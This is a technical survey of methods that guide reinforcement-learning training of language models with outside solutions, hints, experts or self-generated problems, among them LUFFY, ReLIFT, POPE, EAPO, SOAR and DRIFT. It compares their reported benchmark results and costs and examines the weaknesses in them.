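*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LUFFY. It trains on mathematics problems that each come with a solution from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Each group contains this solution and seven attempts by the model being trained. For the outside solution, LUFFY sets the denominator of the importance-sampling ratio to 1 and doesn't clip the ratio.

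In practice, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven attempts fail, the supplied solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each attempt has an advantage of −0.125. If four of the seven succeed, the solution's advantage is 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The solution therefore has less influence as the model learns the problem, and the method doesn't need to predict how difficult the problem will be.

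With a denominator of 1, the ratio is p, the model's probability for the token. The update then raises the token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) in proportion to p(1 − p), which is tiny for unlikely tokens. Yan and colleagues found that the model mostly reinforced the parts of DeepSeek-R1's text to which it already assigned a high probability, and its attempts soon lost their variety. To counter this, they replaced p with p/(p + 0.1), which makes the increase proportional to 0.1·p(1 − p)/(p + 0.1)².

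The table gives the push on a token's logit for an advantage of 1.

| Token's probability | Copying, as in supervised fine-tuning | LUFFY without the adjustment | LUFFY with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

The adjustment moves the strongest push from tokens with a probability of 0.5 to those with a probability of about 0.08. A token at 0.001 gets ten times the push it would get without the adjustment, but only a hundredth of what copying would give it. LUFFY therefore seems better suited to strengthening steps the model occasionally takes than to teaching steps it almost never takes.

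On six mathematics benchmarks, LUFFY raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 50.1, compared with 45.5 for RL without outside solutions and 48.2 for supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Without the adjustment, the model improved quickly at first but ended up at the same level as ordinary RL. Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, on harder problems. Its training reward collapsed to zero under ordinary RL but rose steadily with LUFFY.

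### Alternating copying with reinforcement learning

ReLIFT, another method from 2025, trains on supplied solutions separately from the RL update. The model trains mostly by RL, with eight attempts per question. When all eight fail, the question and a stored solution from DeepSeek-R1 go into a buffer, which holds 64 questions in the recommended setting. Once the buffer is full, the model learns to copy the solutions in a supervised fine-tuning step, then returns to RL. Fine-tuning is therefore most frequent early in training, when the model fails most often.

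ReLIFT's design is based on a comparison of RL and supervised fine-tuning. Its developers trained a model with each method on the same 8,000 questions for 120 steps. RL was better at preserving and improving performance on questions the model could already solve, while fine-tuning made more progress on questions beyond its ability. This fits the first two columns of pushes in the LUFFY table, since copying pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

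ReLIFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score across five mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark to 52.6, compared with 46.9 for RL alone and 49.0 for fine-tuning alone. The timing of the fine-tuning and the choice of questions both mattered. Fine-tuning at fixed intervals gave 49.1, and fine-tuning on questions that were not among the hardest gave 45.5, which was worse than RL alone. The developers say that ReLIFT used only 13% of the available demonstrations, although the 8,000 they list, out of 46,000, would be 17%.

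### A stronger baseline

LUFFY and ReLIFT both appeared to beat the older approach of training a model to copy all the solutions before running RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to bugs in widely used supervised fine-tuning software (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*).

The more serious fault affected training that splits each batch into smaller ones to save memory. Only the first small batch was used to update the model. A second fault gave each small batch equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained. LUFFY used software with both faults for its fine-tuning baseline. ReLIFT used another affected program, but the settings that would show whether the more serious fault occurred haven't been released.

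On the six benchmarks that ReLIFT reports, fixing both faults raised the score for fine-tuning alone from 48.3 to 54.0, above ReLIFT's published 52.6. Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods on the six mathematics benchmarks that LUFFY reports.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| LUFFY, published result | 50.1 |
| LUFFY, repeated by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 |
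| ReLIFT, repeated by Limozin and colleagues | 48.8 |
| Corrected fine-tuning alone | 52.2 |
| Corrected fine-tuning, then RL | 57.0 |

They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, and their LUFFY score is well below the published one, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But corrected fine-tuning alone beats LUFFY's published score, and the full sequence scores 3.8 points above the best published result among five mixed methods. It needed only 50 RL steps, instead of 500, to beat all five on mathematics.

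The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning followed by RL averaged 43.7, while the best published mixed method averaged 21.5. After fine-tuning, the model began RL with a training reward of about 60%. With LUFFY, its reward started near zero and stayed largely flat for 500 steps. Yan and colleagues report a much more encouraging result for the same model.

For a trainer who already has 46,000 good solutions, the evidence therefore favours copying them first. Self-aware RL can't do this, because its tasks don't exist until the generator writes them, and it is designed to obtain as few solutions as possible. ReLIFT also keeps some of its main advantage after the correction, which is that it needs few demonstrations. The corrected sequence used nearly six times as many, and its score doesn't show how well it would do with only 8,000.

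### Continuing from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues use outside solutions without training the model to reproduce them. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), gives the model a problem with the start of a human solution and tells it to study this part and continue from there. The model then makes its own attempts, which a program checks as usual. The update applies only to what the model wrote, so the probability ratio includes no outside text.

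To choose how much of the solution to reveal, the researchers divide it at evenly spaced points and look for the shortest opening from which the untrained model solves the problem at least once. If no opening works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without openings, because the aim is for the model to solve them unaided.

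The POPE experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. The model received no part of a solution in the tests that produced the scores below. The columns for 16 attempts give the percentage of problems solved at least once. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
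|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| RL without help | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| RL with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Copying full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Copying an opening and the model's own successful continuation | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

RL without help did surprisingly well, considering how the problems were chosen. POPE added only 1.9 points to the score for one attempt but 9.6 points for 16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve occasionally. Some of the gain on the hard problems could come from remembering particular solutions, because the model was trained on those same problems. The gains of 3.5 points on AIME and 6.8 on HMMT are better evidence of a general improvement.

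Copying the human solutions made the model worse on both competitions than no training at all. Limozin and colleagues used quite different solutions and models, and their results seem to contradict this one. They used tens of thousands of long solutions from a reasoning model to train models that had little practice at long reasoning. Qu and colleagues used concise human solutions to a few hundred problems, and their model already reasoned at length in its own style. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but could not get it to train stably.

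Practice on easier problems was not an adequate substitute for the openings. When Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems without openings, the one-attempt score on hard problems fell from 13.6 to 2.2. With openings, it was 14.0. In the path-finding puzzles that Prakash and Buvanesh studied, by contrast, easier examples had made it possible to learn the hard ones. An experiment with only two problems suggests why the results differ. Practice on a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while practice on an unrelated easy problem slowed it considerably.

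Setlur and colleagues developed a similar method, PrefixRL, which can work without a separate helper. They sampled attempts from a model until one was correct, then started new attempts from openings of various lengths taken from the correct one. On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea, such as a useful lemma, and then jumped. A model trained only on problems with openings got much better at the same problems without them. PrefixRL needed half as much computation, including the initial sampling, to reach the same training reward as fine-tuning on the correct attempts followed by RL.

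A mathematical analysis gives one reason why training with the openings of supplied solutions need not distract the model from learning to solve problems unaided. If the openings come from correct solutions that some version of the model could produce, a version that is best at solving problems both with and without them is also best at solving problems unaided. The proof concerns the best possible result, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach it. Human solutions may not meet the condition, because the model may be unable to write anything like them.

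### When the skill does not carry over

A model that is given the opening of a solution can learn to finish solutions without learning to start them. An earlier version of the POPE paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, warns that this happens when the opening makes the problem too easy. For example, if the opening contains everything except a final addition, the model only practises addition. POPE therefore uses the shortest opening that works.

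Qu and colleagues also found that transfer depends on how the model uses the opening. Under the normal instructions, it often restates or revisits the given steps before continuing. When they forbade this and required the model to begin with the next new step, it solved more problems with an opening but fewer without one, and its unaided solutions no longer resembled those it had written with help.

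They argue that restating and revisiting the early steps gives the model practice at points it could reach on its own. When it later works unaided, it only has to reach one of those points to know how to continue. The experiment supports this, although the changed instruction may have affected the attempts in other ways.

They also expect POPE to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to use an opening. Openings may also help less on some kinds of task. In a competition problem, an opening can reveal an idea that makes the rest manageable. The code puzzles in self-aware RL may instead be hard because the model must track many values without a slip, so the first few steps might not help much with the rest.

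### Having the model write its own version

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed *reference-guided fine-tuning* in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* to give a model a better starting point for RL. They show the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution, usually leaving out the final answer, and tell it to write its own complete solution from the beginning. A program checks the result. Before RL begins, the model trains on its correct solutions to hard problems, including those it wrote without seeing any of the human solution.

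The resulting text is closer to what the model would write unaided, so the model should assign low probability to fewer of its tokens. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on the original human solutions instead, they got much worse results, both before and after RL. This agrees with what Qu and colleagues found.

The hints themselves helped only a little. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems with a hint and 64 without. It solved 70.8% of the problems with hints and 68.6% without them. Wu and colleagues emphasise the 5.85% that it solved only with a hint, but it also solved 3.61% only without one. It would therefore probably have solved some of the 5.85% if given another 64 attempts without hints.

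After fine-tuning, the model solved 72.5% of the training problems at least once in 64 unaided attempts, up from 68.6%. When fine-tuned only on solutions it had written without hints, it solved 70.2%. Wu and colleagues then continued with RL, using DAPO. The table shows their results averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems.

| Fine-tuning before RL | RL with 16 attempts per problem | RL with 64 attempts per problem |
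|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| On solutions written without hints | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| On solutions written with and without hints | 53.7 | 57.3 |

With 64 attempts per problem, fine-tuning on unaided solutions did not change the average score, while including the hinted ones raised it by 1.5 points. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 added 4.6 points even without fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues used a quarter as many problems, so the total number of attempts at each step stayed the same. Some of the apparent need for outside solutions may therefore be a need to concentrate attempts on fewer problems.

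### Costs and errors

The methods differ in how much help they use and in whose text the model learns from.

| Method | What the helper supplies | What the model learns from | Help used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aware RL | A full solution on request | The helper's solution, alongside its own attempts at other tasks | 157 requests |
| LUFFY | A full solution to every problem | The helper's solution and seven of its own attempts | About 45,000 solutions |
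| ReLIFT | Full solutions to failed problems | The helper's solutions and its own attempts, in separate steps | About 8,000 solutions |
| POPE | The opening of a solution | Its own continuation | Openings for 256 problems |
| Reference-guided fine-tuning | Most of a solution, as a hint | Its own complete solution | Hints drawn from solutions to 4,428 problems |

Using fewer solutions doesn't always take fewer resources. POPE must test several openings for each problem before training starts, and reference-guided fine-tuning adds up to 64 guided attempts per problem. Both can use human solutions, which already exist for many competition problems but not for newly generated puzzles. Self-aware RL makes only one kind of request, but it needs a stronger model available throughout training.

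The amount of computation also depends on how long the model's answers become. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, LUFFY took 616 GPU-hours, compared with 1,040 for fine-tuning followed by RL, partly because fine-tuning had taught the model to write very long answers. This comparison is now weaker evidence about which method uses computation more efficiently, because the shortened sequence of fine-tuning and 50 RL steps scored higher than LUFFY with less computation.

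An error in the help does the most damage when the model copies it. Self-aware RL checks whether the helper predicted the correct output, and LUFFY's training set excludes solutions with wrong final answers, but neither checks the reasoning. If a puzzle's output is either true or false, a helper that guesses will be right half the time, and the solver will then learn from whatever reasoning led to a correct guess.

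With POPE or PrefixRL, a misleading opening is more likely to waste attempts than to teach a mistake, because the model earns a reward only if it reaches the right answer. Setlur and colleagues found that a model could learn to reject a poor strategy in the opening. Reference-guided fine-tuning gives similar protection by discarding any attempt with a wrong final answer. In all three methods, the model can still reach a right answer through faulty reasoning of its own.

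In self-aware RL, the Python interpreter calculates the correct output before the solver starts, so the stronger model contributes only the reasoning. A trainer could perhaps do without the stronger model by showing the solver the output, or the values of the variables at each step, and keeping the explanations that work without the hint. Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

The self-aware RL paper also doesn't report whether the solver could later solve the tasks it had received help with, so the only evidence that the help worked is the rise in benchmark scores. Qu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both retested their models on the training problems without help, which shows more directly whether the help had worked.

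## How much help improves training before it harms

Zhang and colleagues trained their model at four settings of τ, from no help to twice the setting they recommend. The average mathematics score rose from 28.0 without help to 32.3 at τ = 0.1, then fell to 27.9 at τ = 0.2. The table also gives the approximate number of correct answers across all 1,547 mathematics problems.

| Score | τ = 0 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 |
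|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 | 57.2 |
| Minerva | 23.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 23.2 |
| AIME | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.8 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 23.9 |
| AMC'23 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics average | 28.0 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| Mathematics problems correct | 550 | 587 | 601 | 524 |
| Code average | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 53.6 |

At τ = 0.2 the average is almost the same as without help, but only because of AMC'23, where three more correct answers add 1.5 points to the average. Scores on the other four benchmarks are all lower than without help. When every problem counts equally, the τ = 0.2 run solved 26 fewer problems than the run without help and 77 fewer than the run at τ = 0.1. The standard error of such a difference is about 27 problems, so luck in answering could explain the gap of 26 but probably not the gap of 77. The runs at τ = 0.05 and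 τ = 0.1 differ by only 14 problems, so either could be the best setting.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many requests the model made at the other settings. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the utility score needed for an even chance of a request from 1.31 to 0.86. For normally distributed scores, this doubles the average probability of a request if difficulty and novelty are perfectly correlated and roughly triples it if they are uncorrelated. The model therefore probably made roughly 300 to 500 requests at τ = 0.2, or 2 to 4% of tasks.

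### Why more help might have lowered the score

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that learning too much from outside guidance will "corrupt the original reasoning pattern of the solver". They don't test this, and the amount of outside text seems small. If the solver made eight attempts per task, 500 solutions would be less than 1% of the responses it learned from after step 50 if each replaced one attempt, or about 5% if each replaced all eight.

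Another possibility is that a higher τ admits tasks that are less worth learning from. This would reduce the benefit per request, but the highest-scoring tasks would still get solutions, so the average should have stayed near 32. It would have fallen to 27.9 only if the additional solutions did harm. The run with the shuffled ranking is evidence against such harm, because solutions to more or less random failures left the average at 28.4, slightly above the score without help.

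The whole pattern could also be chance, because Zhang and colleagues trained only one model per setting. If runs at the same setting varied with a standard deviation of 2 points (a guess, as before), four such runs would span about 4.1 points on average, close to the 4.4-point span of the four scores here.

Repeating each setting with several random seeds would show whether the drop is real. If it is, a trainer could keep the tasks selected at τ = 0.2 but replace the helper's solutions with any correct ones the solver finds in many extra attempts. The likely cause would be the helper's text if the drop then disappeared, or the choice of tasks if it remained. A trainer could also take 157 solutions from lower-ranked tasks, which would separate the effect of task quality from that of the number of solutions.

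### Forgetting

Other experiments give better evidence that outside text can damage a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on outside answers. They ran each method with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

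Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed when the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell substantially with fine-tuning. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks.

How much the model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the original model's probability for an answer and the trained model's. A curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

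Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own text and also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested RL that learned only from right answers, and offline training on outside text that included wrong answers. The RL version forgot as little as GRPO, while the offline version behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. The source of the text therefore affected forgetting more than the use of wrong answers did.

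A small example shows why the model's own text keeps it closer to where it started. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time, using method A in 30% of its attempts and method B in 10%. If training keeps only the right answers in their existing proportions, the model will use A 75% of the time and B 25%. Copying a helper that always uses B would also make the model succeed every time. The distances, averaged over the trained model's answers, are

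own right answers: 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.92

copying the helper: ln(1/0.10) ≈ 2.30.

(This averages over the trained model's answers instead of the original's. In the image classifier, this version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

A model with a success rate of p on a task must change by a distance of at least −ln p to solve it every time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that minimum is 6.9. A task beyond the model's ability therefore requires a large change whatever text the model learns from. A helper adds unnecessary distance when it writes in an unfamiliar style or uses a method the model would rarely choose.

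Training on outside text doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. In the image classifier, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the distance caused less forgetting than RL, and fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about the same amount. These results favour helpers that write like the learner, and self-aware RL uses a helper from the same model family.

Forgetting could explain why the mathematics scores fell in the τ = 0.2 run while the code average barely changed. Self-aware RL trains on code puzzles, so it could damage the model's mathematics, which it doesn't practise. But Shenfeld and colleagues compared training entirely on outside text with training entirely on the model's own text. They say they did not study online training that uses outside text, so their results don't show whether a few hundred outside solutions among tens of thousands of attempts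 would be enough to cause forgetting.

Other experiments suggest that there is no general limit on the amount of help. ReLIFT used between 13 and 17% of its demonstrations, a far higher rate of help than self-aware RL, and still improved on plain RL. Copying had opposite effects in the experiments of Limozin and colleagues and those of Qu and colleagues, which also suggests that an unfamiliar style may matter more than the number of solutions.

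### Advice that fades

A trainer can also reduce help over time, so the model gets advice early and has to work without it later. *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made consulting an expert one of the actions a model can take during training. The learner was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the experts were three copies of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

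The learner reads a mathematics problem and starts to reason. At any turn it can write a request that sends the whole problem, or separate parts of it, to any or all of the three experts at once. At training step s, each reply enters the learner's context with probability 1/s; otherwise the learner continues without it. The maximum number of turns also falls during training. A program scores the final answer, and the RL update applies to what the learner wrote, including its decisions to ask. In the final tests the learner cannot consult any experts.

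The learner gets every reply at step 1, half of them at step 2, a tenth at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. If it asked equally often throughout, the total over 100 steps would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2,

or about five steps' worth of unrestricted advice, half of it in the first seven steps. In practice, the learner also asked less often as training went on.

Song and colleagues report an average of 64.07 on three sets of competition problems for RL with experts, compared with 59.16 for the same RL without experts and 42.53 for the untrained model. They call this measure "Pass@32", but it is the average score over 32 attempts, not the usual share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. They also treat a low "variance" as a sign of stable reasoning, but their formula measures how much the average score differs between problems. A model that always solved half the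 problems and never solved the rest would have a very high variance, even though its results never changed between attempts.

Fine-tuning all of the learner's parameters to copy the experts' answers gave a score of 35.31, 7 points below its score before training. This looks like the damage that Qu and colleagues found, since the learner was already a reasoning model. But the low score may partly reflect a weak baseline. Limozin and colleagues found that faulty software had lowered fine-tuning scores in other studies, and a lighter form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters scored 43.24 here.

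Song and colleagues also compared different schedules. The third column of the table sums the probabilities over 300 steps, roughly the run length at which a fixed 2% would give the same total as 1/s.

| Chance that a reply is accepted at step s | Chance at step 50 | Steps' worth of advice over 300 steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no experts) | 0 | 0 | 59.16 |
| 1/s² | 0.04% | 1.6 | 59.76 |
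| 2% throughout | 2% | 6.0 | 59.65 |
| 1/s | 2% | 6.3 | 64.07 |
| 1/√s | 14% | 33.2 | 62.82 |

Early advice raised the score by 4.9 points, while nearly the same amount of advice spread evenly raised it by only 0.5. The slowest decay provided five times as much advice as the 1/s decay and scored 1.25 points lower. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't clearly show that the extra advice did harm.

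Under the 1/s schedule, about 70% of the advice arrives in the first 50 steps, when self-aware RL keeps its helper off. The two designs don't have to conflict, because Zhang and colleagues wait until the forecasts are good enough to select tasks, whereas Song and colleagues let the learner ask about any problem. But if early help is the most useful, self-aware RL loses a lot by waiting. A trainer could test this by sending randomly chosen failures to the helper in the first 50 steps.

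A gain of 5 points from so little advice is surprising, and more than half of the total gain over the three sets came from AIMO 2025, where the score rose by 9 points. Each schedule also seems to have had only one training run, so the ranking in the table could change if Song and colleagues repeated the experiment. However, they found a similar gain with a different learner, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 49.98 with experts and 45.44 with unaided RL. The first learner also improved outside mathematics, averaging 49.25 on seven other benchmarks compared with 47.15 for unaided RL, so the advice does not seem to have caused forgetting.

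### A teacher that takes fewer turns

An agent that repairs software may take dozens of turns to search files, edit code and run tests. If it learns only by copying a teacher's successful repairs, its training doesn't cover the situations its own mistakes lead to, so an early mistake can make later ones more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of turns.

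DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an older method from imitation learning, reduces this problem by having the teacher show what to do in situations the student has reached. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for language models. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Each turn used either the teacher's action or the student's, chosen at random. The teacher's share of turns was 100% in the first round of training, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three.

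The student trains on the teacher's proposed action at every turn, even when its own action was carried out. The falling share therefore changes which situations the student learns from, but it doesn't reduce the amount of teaching.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. On-policy distillation, the method closest to this one, lets the student take every turn and uses the teacher's probabilities to correct it.

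| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful repairs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student takes the first turns, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with turns mixed at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO barely helped, but it had only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had more than 2,300. DAgger beat on-policy distillation by about 4 points for each student. With 466 test tasks, that is not a large margin for either student alone, but the result is more convincing because it holds for both.

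Additional teaching can also stop being useful when a student learns by copying. On a subset of 100 test tasks, the 4-billion-parameter student that copied complete repairs peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, while the student trained with DAgger reached 26%. In situations created by its own actions, the copying student's behaviour at first grew closer to the teacher's and then began to drift away, which did not happen with the DAgger student.

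These results support mixing in the student's own turns, but they don't show that a trainer should withdraw the teacher. Li and colleagues never let the teacher's share fall below 60%, so it is unclear whether a lower share would help or hurt. They also didn't test whether the students had forgotten other skills, which is a particular concern because all the training text came from the teacher.

### Stepping stones

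A model that can't solve a hard problem may be able to write easier ones that prepare it for the hard one. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* with a method called SOAR. They kept only mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, then made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student.

The teacher writes a small set of questions with answers, and the student trains on them for a few steps. The student then attempts a sample of the hard problems, which the teacher never sees, and the student's improvement is the teacher's reward. When the teacher's average reward stays above a threshold, the improved student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher must then write questions that improve it further.

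Adding the best questions to training raised the share of hard problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the gain was 9.3 points on problems from MATH and 4.2 points on problems from HARP, another mathematics collection. When Sundaram and colleagues instead used the extra computation for more attempts at the hard problems, they did not get the same gains.

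The untrained model solved about 8% of the MATH problems at least once in 32 new attempts, so some of the problems were only rarely solved rather than impossible for it. This is possible because 128 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Even so, training directly on these problems soon stopped producing progress.

Only a third of the most useful questions had correct answers, though 63% were well posed. Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers on a more common reward, which favours questions the student gets right about half the time. These teachers wrote correct answers more often (55%), but their questions helped the student less, probably because the questions had lost about 70% of their variety. For a stuck model, varied and relevant practice problems may matter more than correct answers. Self-aware RL, by contrast, uses its requests to get correct solutions.

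The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself. Sundaram and colleagues take this to mean that writing useful practice problems and solving the hard ones are separate abilities, so a model could help itself learn to solve problems that it can't yet solve.

Such practice may be limited in what it can teach. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examines the most helpful model-written stepping stone for each of 100 competition problems. Most were smaller or more restricted versions of the original problem, and very few taught the solver a mathematical technique it needed. Smaller versions can show a model how to apply a method it already knows, but they seem less likely to teach it a new one.

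SOAR still needs known answers to the hard problems to measure the student's progress. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) describes a method that needs no answer labels. The model writes three easier problems and solves them, and a copy of the model reads some of these solutions before it attempts the original problem and teaches the student. Without labels, though, nothing outside the model corrects its consistent errors.

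### Reusing past successes

A model can also learn from its own earlier solutions to a problem it now fails. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores up to three correct attempts per problem. If every attempt in a later group fails, a copy of the model reads one of the stored solutions and estimates the probability of each token in the failed attempts. The model trains to match these estimates, so it learns which steps the copy rated as unlikely after reading a correct solution. It trains on successful attempts with a modified form of GRPO.

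Luo and colleagues estimate each problem's difficulty from a running average of the model's success rate on it, without asking the model for a forecast. Because the average includes earlier results, it is steadier than the success rate in a single group of attempts. They give less weight to successes on very easy and very hard problems, partly because a model can reason badly and still guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

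Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 79.5% after training on four kinds of science question and on tool use. GRPO reached 63.0% in the same study, though other researchers had got 70.0% with it, and the strongest earlier method had reached 77.4%. Without the stored successes, the average was 74.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the lead over the strongest earlier method was only 0.4 points.

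Stored successes are most useful for problems that the model solves occasionally. At a success rate of 5%, all eight attempts in one pass through the training set fail about two times in three, but ten passes give 80 attempts and a 98% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance after 80 attempts is only 8%. DRIFT has no stored success for a problem that the model has never solved, so it offers no guidance on the tasks for which self-aware RL seeks help. DRIFT also needs the same problem to recur during training, whereas the generator in self-aware RL keeps producing new ones.

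### A small amount of human data

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) adds a little human data to R-Zero, the self-play system whose accuracy eventually declined. The new version, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 question-answer pairs gathered from the web. The proposer receives up to five of these pairs, chosen at random, before it writes a question. The solver trains only on human and model-written questions of medium difficulty, with a target success rate between 30% and 70%.

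The table gives the average over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a separate model trained on the whole collection.

| Training | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

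More human data helped the smaller model at every level. The larger model did slightly better with 5% of the data than General-Reasoner did with all of it. But the two used different training methods, so this is weak evidence that the rest of the data was unnecessary or harmful.

R-Few leaves out questions that the solver nearly always fails, so the human data can't be supplying solutions to impossible tasks. It more likely keeps the proposer's questions varied and sensible. Better example questions might therefore overcome some of the stagnation that Zhang and colleagues want to fix with solutions, and they would be much easier to obtain than a stronger model's help throughout training.

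### Few requests and self-sufficiency

The number of requests a model makes is a poor measure of how much it depends on outside help. Self-aware RL made only 157 requests, but each went to a model with ten times as many parameters as the learner. SOAR made none, yet it needed a lot of computation and a set of hard problems with known answers.

| Method | Stronger model used in training | Other outside information |
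|---|---|---|
| Self-aware RL | 32B helper, on 157 tasks | Results from a Python interpreter |
| EAPO | Three copies of a 32B expert, mostly early on | Mathematics problems with answers |
| DAgger for software agents | 30B teacher, at every turn | Software tasks with tests |
| SOAR | None | Hard problems with answers |
| DRIFT | None | Training problems with answers |
| R-Few | None | About 2,300 or 11,600 human questions with answers |

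Song and colleagues measured dependence on a stronger model by using copies of the learner as its experts. The average score was 58.85, slightly below the 59.16 for RL without experts. It rose to 60.66 with Llama-8B, a model of similar size from a different family, and to 64.07 with the 32-billion-parameter experts. The gain therefore depended on the experts having abilities that the learner lacked, which the number of consultations would not have shown.

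Nobody has made the same comparison for self-aware RL. A 32-billion-parameter model uses roughly ten times as much computation per token as a 3-billion-parameter one, so one answer from the helper takes about as much computation as ten more attempts by the solver. Helping with 157 tasks is therefore equivalent to 1,570 attempts, or about 2% of those the solver made after step 50 if it made eight per task. If training on the correct answers among these extra attempts produced the same gain, the solver would only have needed more tries at well-chosen tasks. Otherwise, the improvement would depend on knowledge from the larger model, even though the solver rarely received it.

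## Teaching a model to ask when each request has a price

EAPO withdraws its experts on a fixed schedule, so the learner eventually has to work without them. A trainer can instead keep help available permanently and, for each request, either charge real money or deduct from the reward. Either way, the model can lose by requesting help it didn't need, or by failing a task when help was worth the charge or deduction.

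### The price threshold

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a request costs c. If the model succeeds with probability p alone and q with help, a request adds q − p to its expected score before the charge. It should therefore ask when

q − p > c, or equivalently p < q − c.

Some systems multiply the reward for a success by a discount d when the model asks for help, instead of subtracting a penalty. The model should then ask when p < d · q, where p is its chance of being right alone and q is its chance with help. With a discount of 0.8 and 60% accuracy with help, the cut-off is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the model should answer alone only if its chance of being right is above 48%. If help raised its accuracy to 95%, the cut-off would be 76%.

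The two kinds of charge differ on nearly hopeless tasks. Suppose the model never solves a task alone and solves it 5% of the time with help. A flat price of 0.12 exceeds the expected reward of 0.05, so a request isn't worth making. A discount that multiplies the reward by 0.8 applies only when the model succeeds, so a request has an expected reward of 0.04 and is worth making. A flat price is more realistic when help costs money whether or not it works.

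### Stating the price in the prompt

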